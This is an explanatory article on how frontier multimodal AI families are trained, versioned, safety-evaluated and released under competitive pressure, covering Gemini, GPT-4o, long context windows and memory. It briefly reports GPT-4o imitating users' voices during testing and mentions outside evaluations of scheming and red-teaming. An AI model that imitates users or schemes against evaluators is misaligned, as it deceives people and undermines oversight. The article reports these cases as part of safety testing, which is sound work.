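# How frontier multimodal AI model families develop, and how competition shapes their release

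## How a model family is built and how a version reaches the public

A model family is a line of AI models that one company sells under one name, in successive versions and several sizes. The best known are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. These companies are called frontier labs because they build the most capable models of their day. All three families are multimodal, which means they take in images as well as text, and Gemini models also take in sound and video. The labs release new models every few weeks. Some are trained from scratch on thousands of chips for months, while others are existing models that have been trained further. Buyers can seldom tell which kind they are getting from the name.

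### Training

A model handles its input as tokens, which are small pieces of data. In text, a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Software also turns pictures, sound and video into tokens, and a natively multimodal model trains on several of these kinds of data together from the start. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model from August 2026, has a limit of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens, according to Google's developer page *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

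Pre-training is the long first stage. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training aims to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This average would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but it is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it gets. If a user asks for a recipe, it may produce another request for a recipe.

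Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that uses tools and acts over many steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data. For post-training, it lists examples of instructions, human judgements about which outputs are better, and material for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score.

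A new base model takes months to develop, partly because pre-training requires so much computation. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A hypothetical model that uses 400 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would finish in about 65 days. Data preparation and smaller trials come before pre-training, and post-training and testing come after. Google DeepMind does not disclose how long Gemini 3 Pro took to train.

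An update that only repeats post-training starts from already trained parameters and usually needs far less data, so it can follow the previous version within weeks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September, gaps of 23 and 20 days. These gaps are weak evidence that the updates only repeated post-training, because a lab can train several models at once. Knowledge cutoffs are better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's cutoff was January 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for the much later 3.8 Flash, gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that users may find it is still January 2025 in some domains. That pattern is consistent with training an older base model on newer data.

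Post-training is not always quick or minor, though. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### Tiers and version numbers

A tier is a size and price class within a model family. Gemini's main tiers are Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* page places Flash between "deep-reasoning Pro models and high-throughput Flash-Lite models". Choosing a tier means trading quality against cost and speed. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until the end of 2026, when both prices double. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists those prices alongside $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $2 and $12 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

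Companies choose their models' version numbers, which are not a measure of how much has changed. The "Model dependencies" line in Google's model cards is more informative because it states whether a model is based on an earlier one. For Gemini 3 Pro, of November 2025, it reads "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that it "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". Gemini 3.8 Flash is likewise based on 3.7 Flash.

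Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, which Google DeepMind's cards *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) trace back through 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro. Models with the same version number can have different parents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out twelve days after 3.1 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) traces it to the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) traces the 3.1 image generator to Gemini 3 Flash.

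So "based on" tells readers that the model was developed from an earlier one, and they can find out which. The wording is close to a field in the European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, where developers are asked to name the earlier model if theirs is "the result of a modification or fine-tuning". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have such documentation ready when a model goes on the market, and to update it for new versions. Most of it need not be public. Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, regulators get their part on request, customers who build on the model get theirs within 14 days, and signatories are only encouraged to consider publishing.

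The phrase "based on" leaves out nearly everything about method. It covers a change of tier (3 Pro to 3 Flash) and a change of output (3 Flash writes text, 3.1 Flash Image makes pictures), which can hardly be the same operation. A smaller model may have learned from a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, or the lab may have resumed pre-training on newer data. The phrase fits both and doesn't indicate how much computing the step took. For architecture and training data, the 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card. Neither the 3.7 nor the 3.8 card describes the newer data behind the March 2026 cutoff.

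### From training to general availability

A lab saves the most time at the start, by deciding to post-train a model it already has. The later steps are shorter, and the lab can save time in each of them too.

Labs begin testing a model during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. Google DeepMind reports that automated and human evaluations ran throughout Gemini 3 Pro's training, and that specialist teams from outside the development group tried to make the model break its rules. For the most severe risks, labs follow a safety framework, a set of written rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon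 or mount a cyberattack. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind requires that full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the company also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro got a full evaluation, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did not, because Google DeepMind judged that it had gained nothing material over 3.7 Flash and concluded from the older model's results that it was "unlikely" to reach any of the levels. Google DeepMind still ran its automated tests on 3.8 Flash. In one of them, compliance with content rules in languages other than English fell by 5.4 percentage points, though Google's reviewers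 attributed such losses mostly to false alarms or mild cases.

This kind of inference is reasonable when little has changed. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also carried worst-case risk estimates over from the parent models, citing the absence of additional biological or cybersecurity data in the new models' training. The inference is harder to justify for Google's 3.8 Flash, because its parent had already passed the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those thresholds exist because a successor might exceed the higher limit, and the model card does not describe the checks that ruled this out.

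Before OpenAI deploys a model, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Companies often change the rules for these decisions. Google has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, according to the dates on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

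A lab's own staff usually get the model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sealed test environments and external release. Outside testers may evaluate the model before or after internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked companies about the order. According to its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that all outside evaluations of scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) came before broad internal use, while another said its outside tests came after.

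Outside testing takes time to arrange, and a lab can save some of that time by handing over an unfinished model. Elon Musk's lab xAI gave outside evaluators an early checkpoint of Grok 4.20, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Internal tests can also overlap with the last stretch of training. xAI ran all the evaluations in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final" version. Early access gives the lab time to fix what testers find, but it means nobody has tested the exact model that customers receive. The earlier the checkpoint, the more this difference matters.

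The developer then writes a model card, also called a system card, which describes the model, its intended uses and limits, and the test results. Google once planned to publish a card for each model and a longer technical report for each family, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025). It now puts full frontier-safety results in separate reports. The report for its newest generation, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

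Companies sometimes publish this write-up only after launch. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", and the card followed on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and be holding back the results until every user had access. Outsiders can't tell from a late card alone which explanation is right. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*.

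Many launches are now staged, meaning that selected users get the model first and everyone else gets it later, at general availability. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, describing it as "rolling out soon". Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that a small group of testers working on cyber defence had it first and that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would be next. Thirteen days after the announcement, Kavukcuoglu declared it available to everyone. Staging lets a lab find problems while few people are exposed to them, and announce a model, with benchmark scores, before the work is done. Google's framework also allows the company to skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

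### Release pressure

Release pressure is the incentive to release a model earlier, or to test it less, because a rival has released one or may be about to. Labs also hurry for reasons that involve no rival, such as a conference date, a large customer who is waiting, or chips that the next project needs. Haste is due to release pressure only if the lab would have kept a later date or a longer list of tests had the competitor's model never existed.

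Release dates rarely show whether labs time their releases in response to one another. Schenck noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both come out within days of the Argon announcement. Such a cluster could form because labs watch each other, or by coincidence if three companies each ship every few weeks.

The labs' own rules are firmer evidence that rivals affect release decisions. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. The reasoning is that another model adds little danger if a comparable one is already available with few safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserves a similar option to adjust its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. This logic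 is sound for a single company, but if every company applies it, the least careful release loosens the standard for the rest. OpenAI's condition is also hard for outsiders to check.

OpenAI has also argued that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company was arguing for common rules at the time, so it had reason to stress the point. Its statement is good evidence that a leading lab feels pressure to release, but showing that this pressure affected a particular launch would require more specific evidence, such as a date or test plan that changed after a rival's announcement.

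## 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT, Gemini and the first models built for images and sound

The clearest early case of a rival's product changing a lab's plans began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a web page where anyone could talk to one of its language models. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the public. *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) gives two reasons. LaMDA's answers could be false, biased or bizarre, and Google feared they would damage its reputation. A chatbot also seemed to leave less room for advertisements than a page of search results, and search brought in about 60% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

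In December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to a memo and an audio recording that the newspaper obtained, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to new AI products, aiming to have them ready for a conference in May. Pichai later said that he had never issued a code red, though he had asked teams "to move with urgency".

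Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Google announced a chatbot named Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Search Engine Land noted that Microsoft planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT the next day. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, the model Google had been holding back. A screenshot in the announcement falsely claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth did that in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion of market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error.

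Google released Bard to the public in March 2023 and kept developing it in a hurry. The Information reported that legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day, and that the team finished in a week what might once have taken a quarter. Google also paid contractors to rate Bard's answers and used the ratings to train it. One contractor told the Washington Post that raters had as little as five minutes to assess detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. Some contractors feared that the time pressure would make Bard unsafe. Google replied that their ratings were one of many inputs.

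LaMDA still had its faults in February 2023, so something else must explain why Google changed its mind. Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard's product team, told Kahn that unreliability had held LaMDA back and that Google was waiting for signs that users were ready for such a product. It began to see those signs in the autumn of 2022. ChatGPT alarmed Google, but it also showed that millions of people would use a chatbot that makes mistakes. A company that didn't fear losing business might also have acted on that information. The 100-day limit and the announcement on the eve of Microsoft's event are harder to explain without competition. The evidence that Google cut its safety tests is weaker, because it comes from a few people's accounts rather than a comparison with an earlier test plan.

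### The merger and the May 2023 promise

Google then had two large AI research groups. Google Brain worked close to the company's products. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, ran as a separate company within Alphabet and was famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In a note to staff published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis wrote that they needed "greater speed" and simpler decisions. Jeff Dean, who had headed Google's AI research, became chief scientist, and Google said his first big project would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". Two people familiar with the matter told Fortune (2023) that Dean would no longer manage large teams.

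ChatGPT's role in the merger is less clear than its role in Bard. When Nilay Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, suggested to Hassabis that Google had merged the groups in reaction to ChatGPT, he accepted the order of events but called the connection "more indirect". He said the labs all had language models of roughly equal ability, but the public's appetite for them came as a surprise. This convinced Google's leaders that AI was ready for everyday products, and that they should stop duplicating work and pool their computing power. An executive has reason to play down a panic, but the need to pool computing power was real, since Google soon trained its largest model on chips in several data centres at once.

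Three weeks after the merger, at its I/O conference in May, Google (2023) announced that this model family was in training and would be called Gemini. Pichai described it as multimodal "from the ground up", efficient at using tools and other software, and "built to enable future innovations, like memory and planning". He presented multimodality and tool use as properties of the model already in training, and memory and planning as possible additions, which he neither defined nor dated. He also said that Gemini would come in several sizes once Google had fine-tuned it and "rigorously tested" it for safety. In the meantime, Bard switched from LaMDA to PaLM 2, a language model Google released the same day.

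Hassabis described more of the plan that summer, telling Nilay Patel that chatbots would become universal assistants that book travel and help with everyday work, but that they still lacked "planning and reasoning and memory". He expected the chatbots of 2023 to look trivial within a couple of years. He also said a central language model could pass specialised problems, such as a chess position or a protein, to another program and then explain the result to the user.

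The planning Hassabis had in mind came from AlphaGo. A neural network evaluates a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then simulates some of those moves, the opponent's likely replies, the answers to those replies and so on, building a tree of possible games. The program plays the move with the best results across the tree. In *Demis Hassabis*, a later podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed putting "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" on top of a large language model. (AlphaZero is AlphaGo's more general successor.) The language model would predict the result of each action, and the search would compare sequences of actions.

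Planning by search had two known difficulties. The first is that it takes a lot of computation, because the program has to run a neural network at every branch. Hassabis argued that a better model needs less search. He estimated that traditional chess programs examine millions of possibilities per decision, AlphaGo tens of thousands and a human grandmaster a few hundred. The second difficulty is knowing which branch is best, because no rule settles whether an assistant has planned a good holiday in the way that the rules of Go settle who has won. Hassabis conceded that goals are much harder to specify outside games. This kind of planning was not ready for the first Gemini. At the model's launch in December 2023, he told the newsletter Platformer, in *Google unveils Gemini*, that planning and longer context windows were still "blue-sky research". He argued that multimodality had to come before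 planning because an agent must be able to see a screen or a room before it can act there.

### How pictures and sound become tokens

All these models are transformers, neural networks that work on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). Text is easy to convert into vectors because every token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for that entry. Pictures have no such vocabulary, so a separate program called an encoder has to produce their vectors.

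The encoder cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each pixel has three colour values, so each square starts as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder turns each list into a vector of the length that the language model uses for words, and adds information about the square's place in the picture. If a user asks "Which step is wrong?" about a photo of homework, the model receives 196 image vectors and a few text vectors as one sequence. Transformers have an operation called attention, in which each position gathers information from other positions, so the vector for the word "step" can take in information from the squares that contain handwriting.

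Recorded sound is a series of air-pressure measurements. Gemini 1.0 takes in 16,000 of them a second, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023). A typical speech encoder divides the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows and measures how strong each pitch is in each one. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, which makes 100 a second. If the encoder then merges them in groups of four, one second of sound becomes 25 vectors, which can carry loudness, pitch and rhythm as well as the words.

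Gemini handles video as a series of still frames. At one frame a second and 196 vectors a frame, a minute of silent video would take up 11,760 tokens of the context window. Gemini 1.0 had a window of about 32,000 tokens, so less than three minutes of video would have filled it. This helps explain why the far larger window of Gemini 1.5 mattered so much for video. Sampling frames also loses information, because a gesture that lasts half a second can fall between two frames.

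Producing pictures takes one more step, because next-token prediction needs a finite list of candidates and an image vector can take infinitely many values. Google used what it calls discrete image tokens. In the usual version of this method, the encoder replaces each part of a picture with the closest entry in a learned list of several thousand visual patterns. The picture becomes a sequence of entry numbers, which the model learns to predict the same way it predicts words. A decoder then turns the predicted numbers into pixels.

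### Pipelines and jointly trained models

A company can also build a multimodal product from separate models that pass text to one another. In such a voice assistant, a speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a language model generates a reply from the transcript, and a speech synthesiser converts the reply to audio. Engineers can replace any of the three parts without retraining the others, and can read the text passed between them when something goes wrong.

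The weakness is that the language model receives only the transcript. Two recordings with the same transcript therefore get the same distribution of replies, even if one person says "I'm fine" cheerfully and the other says it through tears. If two people talk at once, the recogniser may drop one of them or merge their words into one sentence. A designer can add labels for emotion or speaker, but these record only the distinctions chosen in advance. Converting pictures to text loses information in the same way. A text recogniser would extract the equations from the photographed homework but not the drawing of the slope they describe.

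A jointly trained model receives the sound or image vectors themselves and can learn to use whatever in them helps predict the right output. But models vary in how much of them is trained jointly. Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model, joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model, kept both fixed and trained only the connecting layers. Google cites Flamingo as an inspiration for Gemini's image encoding, though Gemini was multimodal from the beginning. Yet even Gemini 1.0 received sound as features from the Universal Speech Model, an existing Google speech system. Google justifies calling the result native by arguing that these features preserve nuances that "are typically lost" when software first turns the sound into text. By that reasoning, a natively multimodal model can contain parts developed earlier, provided they pass on more than a transcript.

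### GPT-4 with vision and Gemini 1.0

OpenAI offered image input before Google's new model did. In March 2023, after six months of testing, it announced GPT-4, which accepts both images and text. At first, only one partner could use image input: Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Paying ChatGPT users got it that autumn, in the same update that let them speak to ChatGPT. The voice feature was a pipeline of the kind just described, so ChatGPT could process images directly but received only a transcript of the user's speech.

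Google launched Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes, named Ultra, Pro and Nano. It trained all three on text, images, audio and video together. Google added Pro to Bard the same day, and Nano, which was distilled from larger Gemini models, was small enough to run on a phone. Platformer reported that Google held Ultra back until the following year to complete trust and safety testing. Pressure from OpenAI had therefore not removed every check, although Google published Ultra's scores during the testing.

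Google used those scores as evidence that a model trained on different kinds of data together can match specialised systems in each field. Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including all nine for images, all six for video and all five for speech. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 62.4%, more than five percentage points above the previous best. The results show that a jointly trained model can perform this well, but joint training may not have caused the gains, because Ultra was also very large and trained on a great deal of data. Isolating the effect of joint training would require comparing Ultra with separately trained models that had the same combined size and training data.

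A six-minute video was the best-known evidence from the Gemini launch and also the least reliable. In it, a person drew a duck, hid a ball under cups and played rock, paper, scissors while Gemini commented aloud, apparently as it watched. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported the next day that the conversation had not happened as shown. Google confirmed that it had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed the prompts. Its blog post for developers included some of those prompts, and the one for rock, paper, scissors contained a hint that the hand signs were part of a game. Google said in its defence that the prompts and answers were real, if shortened, and that the video illustrated what people could build with Gemini. The video's YouTube description also disclosed that Google had reduced the delays.

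Recognising a game from three stills and a hint is a real ability, consistent with Google's technical report on Gemini. Following a live scene is harder because the model has to take in new frames continuously, decide when to speak and reply in time. The video gave viewers every reason to think Gemini 1.0 could do this, but Google had not shown that it could.

Google had nonetheless kept the multimodal part of its May promise within seven months, at least for input, but Gemini 1.0 could produce only text and images, not sound. In May 2024 Google (2024) still described Gemini as "one model, with all the modalities built in". A year later Logan Kilpatrick, who works with developers at Google DeepMind, gave a more modest account in his talk *A year of Gemini progress + what comes next* (Kilpatrick, 2025). He said Google had wanted a single model for audio, images and video from the start and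 had just announced native speech. Video generation still required a separate model, Veo, which he hoped to see in the main Gemini model one day. Albergotti reported in Semafor that relying on multimodal training data had slowed Google's start a little, which made it look further behind than it was.

### GPT-4o and the delay in conversation

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before that year's Google I/O. The "o" stands for "omni". According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video, produces text, audio and images, and processes all of it with the same neural network. It was a direct replacement for ChatGPT's voice pipeline, which OpenAI said took an average of 2.8 seconds to reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o were 0.32 seconds on average and 0.23 at best, close to the pause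 people leave in conversation.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the single network accounts for only part of the improvement. If both old versions used the same speech recogniser and synthesiser, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 2.6 seconds, so almost half of the slower pipeline's delay came from the choice of language model rather than the number of stages. GPT-4o was also much faster than GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 then on sale, even for plain text. A pipeline can also reduce its delay by starting to speak before it has finished writing. A single network avoids the wait for a finished transcript, but the drop from 5.4 seconds to 0.32 reflects both that saving and the faster model.

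The single network certainly changed the information available to the model. OpenAI said at the launch that in the old pipeline GPT-4 could not directly observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers, and could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies. GPT-4o could in principle do all of these, but how it does them is not public. *Mini-Omni2* (2024), an attempt to build an open model with similar abilities, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical specifications. Mini-Omni2 used existing encoders for images and speech, much as Google had done with sound in Gemini 1.0.

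The same freedom meant that GPT-4o could speak in the wrong voice. The conventional synthesiser in a pipeline uses the voice its makers gave it, but GPT-4o generates sound token by token, and in rare cases during testing it began to answer in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI trained it on examples in a few approved voices and added a second program that stops the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, but about 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false, so it also ended some conversations unnecessarily.

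A model that hears a voice directly can also be asked to judge the speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions such as how intelligent someone sounds, and to hedge when a user asks about an accent. The released version responded correctly to such questions 84% of the time, up from 60% in an early version. It also refused 98% of the requests to identify a person by voice that it should refuse, up from 83%.

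OpenAI's testing did not fully cover what the model could do with audio. The company made many of its audio tests by having a synthesiser read existing text tests aloud, and in most cases it scored only the words of the reply. It acknowledged that such tests may miss intonation, background noise and people talking over each other, which a jointly trained model can process but a pipeline loses. The moderation software checked transcripts of the conversation, so a threat that depends on tone of voice would look harmless. More than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, did speak with versions of the model directly, which partly makes up for the limits of the synthesised tests.

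A single network could still be better at handling some media than others. *OmnixR* (2024) converted text questions into images, audio and video. Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3, Anthropic's first family with image input, did worse on these versions than on the plain text. Because the questions contained only words, a pipeline with a good transcriber would have lost little on them. The benchmark did not measure the advantage jointly trained models have when a sound or picture contains information that words leave out.

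The researchers could test only Gemini on sound, because the other companies' developer services did not yet accept it. OpenAI later offered GPT-4o's audio to developers as a separate version. *OmniVox* (2025) reports that the standard GPT-4o service did not accept audio and that the audio version required it. The name GPT-4o therefore covered several products, and no customer could send both sound and pictures to the "omni" model in one request.

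### What current models do

Feeding sound straight into the model has since become standard for voice products. *OmniVChat* (2026) describes how Google's Live API, a service for real-time applications, takes continuous streams of audio, images and text. OpenAI turned the voice version of GPT-4o into a separate product line. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests that version's successor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, and a cheaper Mini tier. These models can also call other software during a spoken conversation, for instance to look up a booking.

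Neither company publishes much about how its voice models work, but the makers of open models do. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni has a part called the Thinker, which takes in all the media and writes text, and another called the Talker, which produces the audio tokens. This resembles the back half of the old pipeline, except that the Thinker processes the sound itself. According to *Omni-Persona* (2026), MiniCPM-o divides time into short slices and interleaves visual input, audio input and speech output, so it can keep taking in sound while it speaks. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal still follows something like the Flamingo approach. Its developers left a trained language model unchanged and added small trainable modules for images and speech. This gives up some of the benefits of joint training but prevents the additions from damaging the model's existing language ability.

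## 2024 to 2026: from longer context to lasting memory

AI companies and researchers use "memory" for three different mechanisms, and the memory that Google foresaw for Gemini in May 2023 could have been any of them. A longer context window lets a model take in more at once, but a new conversation starts with an empty window. Stored notes are text that software saves outside the model and inserts into later conversations. The third mechanism changes the model's weights, or parameters, after release. The assistants on sale in December 2026 use long context windows and stored notes, while learning through weight changes remains mostly a research topic.

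### Longer context windows

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. Its standard window was 128,000 tokens, four times that of Gemini 1.0, and a limited group of developers and business customers could try up to 1 million. A 1-million-token window can hold an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 700,000 words, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *Our next-generation model*. In May, Google invited developers to sign up for a window of 2 million tokens (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*).

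Google's main evidence that the model could use such a window was the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a tester hides a sentence stating a fact in a long, unrelated text, then asks the model about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to 1 million tokens. Google's technical report gave a similar success rate for research tests on text of up to 10 million tokens. In a more demanding test, Google put a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the window. Without further training, the model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same manual. It would still need the manual again in the next conversation.

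Rivals have since caught up. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the models that support up to 1 million tokens. Windows of 10 million tokens have not become standard, probably partly because of cost.

Much of the cost comes from attention. In every layer, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them. To produce a new token, it computes another vector, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. The better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the result:

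output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V contain all the keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Engineers call the stored keys and values the key-value cache. It saves the model from recomputing them for the whole text at every step, but it takes up a lot of space:

size in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × s × w

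L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (attention units that work in parallel) in each layer, s the number of tokens and w the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. Google does not publish Gemini's dimensions, but Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works through the case of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. It has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and keys of length 128, and it stores each number in 2 bytes. One token therefore needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. For a model with these dimensions, the cache grows as follows:

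| Tokens in the window | Size of the cache | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 10.5 GB | 1 |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 5 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,277 GB | 41 |

The weights of the same model take up 140 GB, but one copy can serve many users at once, while each conversation needs its own cache. The chip also has to reread the cache for every token it generates. At 128,000 tokens, a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes a second spends about 12.5 milliseconds per token just reading the cache.

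Developers can shrink the cache by storing numbers less precisely, sharing keys and values between layers, or discarding tokens that seem unimportant. Discarding is risky because a later question may depend on a passage the model can no longer recover. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has published the most about its methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model needs 10% of its predecessor's cache at 1 million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that shares keys and values across layers and stores them at 4-bit precision. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. That figure excludes a separate cache for the most recent tokens, which has a fixed size and so adds little in long texts.

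A model that can take in a million tokens may still use them badly. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, roughly 128,000 tokens, and asked for a run of five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time. The researchers then added eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. Opus's score fell to 1% when the decoys were scattered through the list, but it scored 98% when the same kind of decoys were close to the correct run. Opus could evidently tell the right answer from a near miss, so the difficulty was in searching a long text for candidates. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern at lower scores.

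The collapse is partly due to the test's limits. The researchers allowed 16,000 tokens of output, including reasoning, and most failures happened because the models ran out. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%, though its scores on the harder versions stayed well below that. Scattered decoys also lowered scores less in real documents, where Opus's score fell from 61% to 49%.

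Qin and colleagues tested four models on 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The passages needed for an answer typically made up less than 1% of the text. At equal length, models generally did worse when a question required more evidence, more scattered evidence or more dependent steps of reasoning, although Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions that needed more evidence. Extra length also hurt more when the evidence was scattered. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of text length within a task lowered scores by 2.0 percentage points with scattered evidence and 1.1 with evidence close together. These declines are modest, though the abstract calls the one with scattered evidence sharp. The results suggest that length is a poor guide to difficulty, but they don't show that current models fail at long documents in general.

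### Notes stored outside the model

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT on 13 February 2024, two days before Google announced Gemini 1.5. The programmer Simon Willison found a new tool called "bio" in the instructions that ChatGPT receives at the start of each conversation. As Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the model sends the tool a piece of text, which the software saves and inserts into future conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. It can do this without any change to the model's weights because the software adds the saved line to the second conversation's prompt.

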